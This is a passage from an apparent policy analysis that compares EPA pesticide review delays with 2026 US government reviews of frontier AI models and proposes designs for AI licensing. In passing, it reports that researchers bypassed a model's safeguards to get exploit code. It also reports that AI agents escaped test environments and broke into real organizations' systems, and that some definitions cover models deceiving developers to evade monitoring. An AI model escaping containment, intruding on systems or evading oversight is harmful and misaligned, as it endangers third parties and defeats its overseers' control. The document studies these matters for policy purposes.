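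Patents can make a slow process more expensive. Suppose a company patents a chemical for 20 years at the start of development. If development and review take 12 years, the company has eight years to sell the product without direct copies. Two more years in EPA's queue would remove a quarter of that time. The ten years of exclusive rights over data partly offset this loss, since they start only when EPA registers the product, so a delay does not shorten them.

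### The years before EPA and the years inside it

The most widely quoted figures come from industry groups that want faster approvals. CropLife America's *EPA Registration Delays* (2026) states that each new product takes 10 to 13 years of development and hundreds of millions of dollars in research. It does not break down either figure or specify whether the years include EPA's review.

The reduced-risk food ingredients that EPA decided on in fiscal 2025 had waited about four years. If the industry's figure for development time includes EPA's review, that wait would be between a third and two-fifths of the total. Had EPA met its legal deadline of 18 months, the whole process would have been more than two and a half years shorter, and the review would have taken up about 14 to 20 percent of it. If the industry's figure leaves out the review, the whole process now takes 14 to 17 years.

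Most of the time it takes to bring a new pesticide to market comes before the company applies for registration. Companies spend part of that time on discovery, which they would have to do under any law, and part on tests that EPA requires. By 1989 health and environmental tests took up almost half of research spending, so the burden of regulation was much larger than the wait for a decision. Companies would have done some of that testing anyway, because they want to know whether a product will harm their customers.

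The long wait is also fairly recent. Terry Kippley, head of the Council of Producers and Distributors of Agrotechnology, told AgWeb's *Could Government Efficiency Efforts Break the Dam in EPA’s Pesticide Approval Backlog?* that the industry used to have certainty from EPA, and that until the pandemic the agency "was really operating in a way that we could do business." Because Kippley often criticizes the delays, his account is useful evidence that premarket review can work tolerably well for an industry. He blames the change on low funding and extra work during the pandemic, such as approving sanitizing products.

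### The European comparison

The European Union is a useful comparison because the same multinational companies sell pesticides there under stricter rules. With narrow exceptions, EU law bars substances that cause cancer or have certain other dangerous properties, even when careful use would limit the risk. If strict review stopped invention, few new products would appear in Europe.

The 2025 review of insect control lists insecticides registered since 2011 and whether the EU has registered them. The EU had registered four of the first seven (spirotetramat, cyantraniliprole, sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone). The other three, which the review lists as first registered in Japan, had no EU registration. A company can evidently develop an insecticide without being able to sell it in Europe, if other markets are large enough to pay for it.

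Strict rules do not always mean later approval. The weedkiller diflufenican is approved in the EU but was still awaiting approval in the United States in 2026, Agri-Pulse reported. By June 2025, EPA had proposed to register it.

These examples are too few to measure the effect of European law. That would take a count of new approvals in Europe and the United States, covering the same kinds of product and the same years. But the comparison would still miss part of the effect, because companies develop pesticides for the whole world. If European rules led a company to drop a chemical early, American farmers would lose it too, and it would be missing from both counts.

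### What growers lose by waiting

CropLife America wants quick decisions on six products in particular. According to the list Agri-Pulse obtained, four are new active ingredients: the weedkillers epyrifenacil, trifludimoxazin and diflufenican, and the fungicide pyraziflumid. The other two are new uses for the weedkillers isoxaflutole and florpyrauxifen-benzyl. Other countries have approved all six.

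Duane Simpson, who heads the National Council of Farmer Cooperatives, told Agri-Pulse that a two-month delay at EPA sometimes becomes a one-year delay. Farm suppliers decide in the fall what to stock for the next year, and manufacturers need time to get state approvals and increase production. In the meantime, a farmer whose weeds have become resistant to older products may have few good options. EPA's proposal for diflufenican, for example, targeted waterhemp and Palmer amaranth, two difficult weeds in corn and soybean fields.

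The industry group CropLife America argues that delays lead to higher pest losses, lower yields and higher food prices, but it does not estimate the size of any of these effects. The loss from a delay depends on how much better the new product is than what farmers already use, and for some of the six the difference may be small.

A delay may also prevent harm. Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety told Agri-Pulse that EPA has classified isoxaflutole as "likely to be carcinogenic to humans," and that the agency had not assessed whether trifludimoxazin evaporates and drifts after spraying. He said Australia requires significant protective measures for trifludimoxazin that EPA does not. If he is right, the United States would gain little by approving trifludimoxazin sooner on the current terms.

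### The fast track for lower-risk products

EPA's lower fees and shorter deadlines for reduced-risk products should reward companies for inventing safer pesticides. The number of "safer" ingredients the agency registered rose from three in 1990 to 19 in 1997, and from 1994 onward they outnumbered the others every year. An EPA update from the 2000s lists 11 new conventional ingredients, five of them marked as reduced risk.

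It is hard to say how much of this came from faster review. Many of the safer products of the 1990s were biological, and these needed less data and cost much less to test. Companies were also looking for alternatives as regulators restricted older chemicals. Still, all three explanations involve regulation, which suggests that a regulator can influence what an industry invents by making some kinds of product cheaper to approve.

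The speed advantage has since largely disappeared. At the end of fiscal 2023, 39 reduced-risk ingredients for food crops were waiting for a decision, compared with 20 ordinary ones, according to EPA's *Number of PRIA Actions Pending as of the End of FY 2023* (2024). In fiscal 2025, EPA turned down no requests for reduced-risk status. All the applicants may have deserved it, but priority does little to speed up a review when most of the pending ingredients have it and the same scientists review everything.

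Another EPA incentive, created in 2023, gives the maker of a new product against disease-carrying insects a voucher for faster review of a later application. EPA issued the first voucher in November 2024 to MosquitoMate, for a strain of bacteria used to control mosquitoes. No other company applied for one in fiscal 2025, and MosquitoMate had not used its voucher by the end of that year.

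## The first US government reviews of AI models before release

The US government set up a formal process for reviewing AI models before release only in June 2026, so direct evidence of delay exists for only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public at least 12 days later than planned because officials asked it to wait. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when the government restricted it, and customers lost access for 19 days. The government also reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the length of that review is not public. By comparison, EPA's recent decisions on reduced-risk food ingredients took about four years.

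### Executive Order 14409

Some testing had already taken place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both before and after release. CAISI, the federal testing center within NIST, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an AI-written news report. CAISI could test these models but had no power to stop a release.

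The White House became more interested after Anthropic announced in April that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying and codebreaking agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

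The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days come before the model goes to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so it would allow a model to spend a month with the government and then several more weeks with a small group of companies.

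Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This provision limits only what officials may do under that section, not their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive security work, through the Project Glasswing program.

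The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

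Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. But an anonymous senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to the controls only after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat, so outsiders cannot check whether it had other reasons for concern.

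The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the new classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

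The model came back with a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and sends them to an older model. EPA's reviews often end similarly, with a product that people can buy but must use under tighter restrictions. Counting only the days of delay leaves out how these restrictions affect customers.

This was a recall, since Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. EPA's nearest equivalent is the emergency suspension it used against Dacthal, but EPA published its reasons and the manufacturer could request a quick hearing. Anthropic had no comparable public process and negotiated in private. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

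The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if disclosing it can lead to a shutdown. Pesticide makers have the same incentive to withhold information, which is one reason the law requires them to report new evidence of harm.

### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5.

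OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day. He said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the government picking the customers," teiss reported. The company called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, according to The National (2026).

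On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Those 12 days are the best available measurement of delay from government review of an AI model, but the public may have waited a little longer, since clearance is not the same as launch. The government had also seen OpenAI's plans and the model's capabilities before June 26, and the length of that earlier look is unknown.

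OpenAI also planned to keep testing the model during the wait. Fortune (2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the launch, on top of the 700,000 hours of computing that OpenAI had already used for automated attacks. If OpenAI would have held the model back for this testing anyway, the government's request added little delay. Altman's comment suggests that it would not have. In that case, the request caused the whole delay, but OpenAI put some of the time to good use.

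### The unpublished framework and GPT-6 Astra

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline, an official confirmed to CBS News on August 3 without giving details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed unanswered questions about it, including which models it covered.

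Officials briefed selected firms on the framework in early August, but the firms still had questions about how long a review would take and who would carry it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The same article reported that OpenAI was delaying its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities under the company's own safety rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its other models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

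OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security. It held back larger training runs for future Astra versions longer and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorized.

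OpenAI released Astra on September 3, almost four weeks after it announced the slowdown. A limited group of organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The day before the release, in an interview covered by Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process" and did not say how long it took. OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), does not mention the review.

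The review may have fitted entirely within the weeks OpenAI was already spending on safeguards, in which case it added no delay. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's delay was entirely its own idea. Two months earlier, the government had shut off a competitor's model with 90 minutes' notice, which would have given OpenAI good reason to be careful.

Later that month OpenAI abandoned the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. A company can thus block a model entirely under its own standards, which no government review had done by then. But a company can also loosen those standards. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities went beyond what it could control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that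 the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

### How much delay the reviews caused

| Model | What the government did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Restricted it three days after release | 19 days off the market |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted it under the same order | 14 days for some US organizations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview before the full launch | 12 days until clearance |
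| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before release | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown |

Officials may well have seen some of the last three. In June Anthropic promised the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and that promise seems to cover Fable 5.2. But the results of these reviews are secret, and the government publishes no list of the models it has examined.

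Opponents of licensing estimate that a model lasts 10 to 15 months before it is replaced. Twelve days is 3 or 4 percent of that time, and a full 30-day review would take 7 to 10 percent, so neither comes close to a freeze. Competition also continued, as Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI released Astra.

However, the sample is tiny and unusual. Its models alarmed officials more than most releases would, so a typical review might be quicker. But these models also had the attention of senior people at the White House and Commerce, whom their makers could call directly. A company whose model was fortieth in line could expect less attention and might wait longer. Much of the wait at EPA may come from its long queue, and the government has not yet had a queue of AI models.

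The reviews also had a narrow purpose. The executive order covers hacking ability, which testers can measure by giving a model software to break into. A law requiring developers to show that a model is safe in general would raise questions that nobody yet knows how to test, so the answers would take longer or never come. The order also lets companies decline to take part. Under a statute, the government could refuse to let a company release a model, and companies and advocacy groups could challenge its decisions in court, as they do with pesticides.

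Any effect on invention would take years to appear. The slump in new pesticide ingredients came about five years after Congress tightened the law. Half a year of AI reviews can show that the government can decide on a model within weeks, but not whether companies would train fewer or different models if they expected to need permission every time.

### Who tests the models

Under the order, the NSA runs the classified tests and sets the threshold, and its director decides whether each model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside experts are in a position to catch the agency's errors. EPA also writes the standards that its pesticide reviewers apply, but it publishes its test guidelines, so a company can find out in advance what it has to measure.

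CAISI has more experience working openly with developers, and it tested Anthropic's safeguards in June. The Atlantic Council describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI, rather than the NSA, to oversee frontier models, although Altman supported the order. The Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped design the framework, and White House offices made the request about GPT-5.6. A company therefore deals with at least five parts of the government, and it is unclear which of them can approve a release.

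EPA's backlog suggests that staffing matters a great deal, but the order does not specify how many people do this work, and no published figure seems to exist. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on money agencies already have and leaves the resources for building the tests unclear. The order does direct the government's personnel office to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists.

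The companies under review will provide some of the help. Anthropic has promised government testers significant computing power and technical staff to work beside them. This should speed up the tests, since the company's engineers know the model best. It also makes the testers dependent on the company they are testing, a concern similar to the AI Now Institute's complaint about drug companies funding the FDA.

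### Whether this is licensing

The administration says that the reviews are not a form of licensing. The executive order disclaims licensing, the White House calls participation voluntary, and in July its outgoing AI adviser ruled out a formal licensing system.

Conner, whose October article called the arrangements a "de facto" licensing system, had already argued this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government decides which models are covered, who may use them early and when the public gets them. He thinks OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 because of an implicit threat, since the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware reported, citing a source, that officials had cautioned OpenAI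 against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval.

By July the government's role had also spread to the partner programs, through which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organizations could use their most dangerous models. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating the choice, as Constantin (2026) recounted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House again said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

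The government is right about the law, because a developer that skipped the review would not break any rule in the order. In practice, though, GPT-5.6 looked much like a licensed product, since OpenAI had it ready and waited for officials to clear it. The real test would come if a developer refused to take part and released a powerful model anyway, but none is known to have done so.

Some critics of licensing and some supporters of stronger AI laws agree that the present system is too arbitrary. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who is now at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls. Conner thinks the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he distrusts the people applying them. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is fighting in court,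 while the Commerce Department was testing models under an agreement with the company. Conner also imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model, or delaying a company that competes with one in which his family has invested. Neither is known to have happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out.

Secrecy is the most damaging difference between these reviews and pesticide registration. EPA has to publish figures on its deadlines, so the public can see that it misses most of them. An applicant can look up the deadline for its category and complain when EPA misses it. Neither the public nor most AI developers can tell whether a model's review ran late, because they have not seen the rules. The administration may need to keep its hacking tests classified, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. But that does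 not justify hiding how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

Large companies know more about the review framework than small ones. According to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed the framework in August. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its publication, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Anthropic has said that it worked closely with the government for about ten weeks while officials developed the approach in the executive order. Such cooperation is a reasonable way for officials to learn about a new technology, but it also gave one company a head start in understanding the rules and a chance to shape them.

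The framework probably does not affect most small developers yet, because their models are not good enough at hacking to be covered. The exception would be a developer that publishes its model's weights. The government could not shut off such a model as it did Fable 5, so officials would have more reason to delay its release, and the developer is among the least likely to have seen the rules.

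## Designing review for AI models from the pesticide record

Several proposals from 2026 would let the US government stop an AI model from reaching the market. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Congress in June for a law letting the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block models included in a draft that would also override state AI laws. How much such a power slowed AI progress would depend on details such as which changes to a model need a new application and what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Pesticide law has had to settle most of the same details.

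### Which models need review

Pesticide law covers almost everything sold to kill a pest, and EPA has more than 2,000 applications pending. An AI law could avoid such a queue by covering very few models, but it would need a definition that keeps the number small as the technology changes.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not among the most capable, but the extra duties apply until the Commission agrees. Independent experts led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the Act. They expected the duties to cover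 only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. An agency with only enough staff to oversee 5 to 15 companies could not cope with hundreds of models.

Training compute is also a weaker guide to a model's ability than it used to be, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, citing OpenAI's o1. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raise the same problem.

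Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend using computing power as a first filter and tests of a model's abilities as a second. They think regular updating may be the most important part of an AI law, and point out that the final draft of California's SB 1047 allowed no updates except an inflation adjustment. Companies worry that an agency could change the definition without warning, and legislators worry that it could stretch the law to ordinary chatbots. To limit both risks, Weil and colleagues suggest fixed review dates and a clause confining the law to, for example, the most advanced models.

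Anthropic's proposal combines the 10^25 threshold with a test of company size. It would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would exempt most startups, but a small company could build a dangerous model and stay outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the same gap in their plan for regulating companies.

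### What counts as a new model

EPA avoided thousands of reviews by deciding on each active ingredient once and applying the result to every product that contained it. The AI equivalent would be to review a base model once and let other companies build applications on it without seeking separate approval. But AI models, unlike pesticide ingredients, change over time.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one. They suggest that a regulator could draw a line either by testing both versions and comparing their behavior, which is thorough but expensive, or by using a cheaper indicator, such as the amount of data or computing used in the modification. Researchers would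 first have to find out how well such indicators predict changes in behavior.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes. This threshold is easy to apply and keeps most small companies out of the system, but a company can strip out a model's safeguards with far less computing.

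In the EU, a model that its original developer later changes, including by fine-tuning, still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The European Commission's code instead requires the developer to update its risk report when a change undermines its reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new assessment before release.

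A licensing law could similarly have the regulator approve a model along with a written safety argument based on stated limits on tools and computing. The developer would apply again only when it went beyond those limits. Asking whether the old argument still holds is more useful than asking whether the model is new, because tests can help answer the first question.

EU rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some medical ones, are closer to licensing by version. A "substantial modification" creates a new system that needs its own assessment, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). One example in the AI Act is a change of operating system that could affect compliance. This rule could require a great many reviews because, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses, these systems change often and people put them to new uses. *Defining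 AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also finds that the Act does not clearly define an AI model, so it is uncertain whether the law covers some modified ones.

Any review of a base model can miss abilities that come from outside the model. A developer cannot, for example, test its model with tools that nobody has built yet. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient," partly because such gains cost far less than training a new model. FAI, a think tank, suggests that the model may eventually stop being the right thing to regulate.

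The variety of versions also makes it harder to learn from experience. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can pool the records of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If thousands of companies run differently modified versions of a model, an accident with one may reveal little about the others.

### A light route for similar models

EPA can approve a near-copy of a registered pesticide by considering only the risk the copy adds, though these short reviews still run late and the copies share any flaw in the original. The European Commission's code similarly lets a developer skip evaluation by outside experts if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause a disaster, and that the new model scores no higher than the reference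 model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other reason to think the risk has grown.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published in 2025. The second option repeats an old mistake in pesticide law by letting a model never assessed under the code set the standard for later ones. But the code handles flawed reference products better than EPA does. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or put the newer model through the assessment it skipped.

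Regulators can also agree on changes in advance. The FDA lets the maker of a medical device submit a plan for future modifications, such as retraining its software on new data. The plan sets out the tests the maker will run and the results that would count as passing. Changes that follow the plan need no new application, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). The EU has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If the makers describe changes beforehand, those changes do not trigger a new assessment, according to a table in *Update Opacity* (2026).

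Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this can work for large AI models any time soon, because they know of no method for putting limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. But the FDA's approach does not need such a prediction, since the maker commits to running a test, not to a particular result. FDA guidance recommends that the maker record any modification that fails the test and not put it into use. An AI developer could make the same commitment for its monthly updates.

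If each of ten updates makes a model 2 percent better at finding security holes, the final version is about 22 percent better than the original. A regulator that compared each version with the one before would see only small changes, so it has to compare each version with the last one that went through a full review. The larger weakness is that quick tests may miss a new ability altogether.

### A worked queue

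A simple queueing model shows how much these choices matter. Its inputs are invented. Suppose 15 companies, the most the EU code's drafters expected, each release two new models a year. The agency reviews one model at a time and can finish 46 a year, so a review takes about eight days on average. Submissions arrive at random, and review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

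Write μ for the number of reviews the agency can finish in a year, λ for the number of submissions, and W for the average time in years from filing to decision. A new submission finds, on average, L others in front of it, counting the one under review. The agency needs an average of 1/μ years for each of those and for the new one:

W = (L + 1)/μ

(A half-finished review counts as a whole one because, with review lengths that vary in this way, it has as much time left on average as one that has just begun.) Little's law, which also gave the estimates for EPA's queue, says that L = λW. Putting that into the first equation and solving for W gives

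W = 1/(μ − λ)

The wait therefore depends on the agency's spare capacity, the gap between the reviews it can finish and the submissions it receives.

| What companies must submit | Submissions a year | Average time to decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models only | 30 | 3.3 weeks | 2 |
| New models and the 10 largest updates | 40 | 8.7 weeks | 7 |
| New models and the 14 largest updates | 44 | 26 weeks | 22 |
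| New models and one update per company | 45 | 52 weeks | 45 |
| New models and two updates per company | 60 | No limit | Grows by about 14 a year |

Requiring each company to submit one update a year raises the average wait from about three weeks to a year. With 44 submissions, reviewers would be busy 96 percent of the time, which might look efficient, but the wait would take up 40 to 60 percent of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months.

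The table treats an update as being as much work as a new model. If a light route cut that work to a tenth and the 15 companies each sent one update a month, the 180 updates would take as much work as 18 full reviews. Adding the 30 new models brings the total to 48, still more than the agency can do. With an update every three months, the agency could keep up. A version of the formula that allows for two lengths of review gives an average of about 4.6 weeks for a new model and 3.6 weeks for an update. Checking the update would take less than a day, and the rest of the time it would wait behind larger reviews. EPA's small requests may be slow partly for this reason. A separate team for short checks would help, but exempting minor updates entirely would help more.

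A little extra capacity shortens waits a lot when an agency is working near its limit. With 44 submissions a year, raising capacity from 46 reviews a year to 50 would cut the average wait from 26 weeks to 8.7.

Developers often release AI models in the same week, which would make the real wait longer than the modeled one. The wait would be shorter if reviews varied less in length. If the agency took submissions in order, about one in seven would take more than twice the average time.

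The eight-day review may be the least realistic assumption. The European Commission's code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. If the agency did all that testing itself, one team could finish only about 13 reviews a year, and every decision would take at least four weeks. Developers could instead run most of the long tests before filing, while they finish the model, and the agency could check the results and repeat a few of the tests.

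### Fees and deadlines

Pesticide fees come with decision deadlines, but the agency missed those deadlines when it had too few staff. An AI law should therefore set fees that cover enough staff to meet its deadlines.

The drafters of the EU code wanted the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If a US agency had 100 reviewers at, say, $300,000 each per year, including their computing, it would need $30 million a year. Spread over 30 new models a year, that would be $1 million per model, a little less than EPA's fee for a new food-use ingredient. The most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, so the fee would be less than 1 percent of the training cost.

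Smaller companies would find this harder to pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that startups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. A yearly charge based on a company's spending on AI would be fairer than a flat fee for each model. It would also avoid a charge for each update, which could discourage developers from fixing safety problems. Updates that only strengthen safeguards should not require a fee or a wait.

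A yearly charge would only partly fix the agency's dependence on money from the companies it regulates. The agency would not gain or lose money by approving a particular model, but a handful of companies would pay nearly all of the charge and could lobby Congress together to cut it. Ordinary appropriations have their own problem, as EPA's experience with Congress shows.

The deadline should start only when the application is complete. To avoid the EPA's problem of finding gaps in applications late, the licensing agency should have to check completeness within days, using a published checklist and software like the FDA's.

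### When the deadline passes

When EPA misses a deadline, the applicant bears the whole burden of the delay, whereas the automatic approvals of the 1938 drug law put the risk on the public. AI regulators could choose something in between, because developers can release a model in stages. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model to a limited group of customers under close monitoring. An official could block this limited release only by signing a written order with reasons and an end date. Third Way, a Washington think tank, proposes something similar in *Check Before Launch*, which calls for mandatory review. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block or release one would have to be "time-bound and reversible." *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person to be responsible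 for every consequential decision inside an AI company, so that responsibility is not lost in a committee. The same rule would suit a regulator that keeps a model off the market.

An overloaded agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline. That risk is tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the government can order the developer to shut it off, as it did in effect with Fable 5. But if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if a person can intervene beforehand. Weights would therefore have to stay unpublished by default until the agency decides. This would put open-source developers at a disadvantage, especially if the agency were slow.

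Companies could also exploit a default release by answering the agency's questions slowly until the deadline passed. The law could pause the deadline while the agency waits for an answer, but EPA's record with extensions suggests that the agency should also publish the total review time, including pauses.

### Approvals that expire

One weedkiller stayed registered for almost eight years after its missing studies were due, because its registration continued until EPA acted. An AI law could reverse that default by setting an end date for any approval granted before a test was finished. The approval would expire on that date unless the developer submitted the results, so the agency could end it without having to notice the missing test or win a dispute over it.

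A conditional approval should expire only if the developer submits its results late. If they arrive on time, the approval should continue until the agency has read them. Otherwise a backlog at the agency would take good models off the market, which did not happen with older pesticides. The approval period could be as short as six months, since the European Commission's code already asks developers to update the report on their most capable models that often unless an exception applies.

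The threat may not be credible for a popular model. Hospitals and businesses build their software on particular models, and a sudden shutdown would hurt them more than the developer's missing paperwork does. Politicians would be tempted to extend the deadline, as Congress has done for EPA. A gradual penalty would be easier to carry out. The approval could first stop covering new customers, then the abilities the missing test concerns, and only later the whole model. Blocking approval of the developer's next model would penalize the developer without cutting off current users.

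### Ordering tests after release

The EPA can order every maker of a pesticide to supply a new study, but it banned Dacthal more than eleven years after such an order. An AI regulator would need shorter deadlines, which AI tests allow, and a suspension that starts automatically when a company misses one.

The Fable 5 dispute shows why the order should go to every developer. If the government had ordered all frontier developers to try the Amazon technique on their own models within a few days and report the results, it would have learned whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, a claim Anthropic disputed. Anthropic's competitors would also have faced the same demand.

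A regulator could also order companies to search their existing records. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Rereading old pesticide studies seldom uncovers missed problems in this way, because those studies include only what their designers thought to measure, whereas a transcript records everything a model wrote.

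The regulator needs to hear about problems before it can order anything. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a "critical safety incident" to include stolen weights, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The European Commission's code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar promise in American law might ease the worry that companies will stop sharing information if it can lead to a shutdown, but only if the regulator had a record of treating honest reports fairly.

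Fast tests also give false alarms. Under a deadline of a few days, researchers have little time to check whether a surprising result comes from a fault in the test. An automatic suspension for bad results would therefore punish companies for measurement errors, so the suspension should apply only when a company fails to run the test.

### Models already in use

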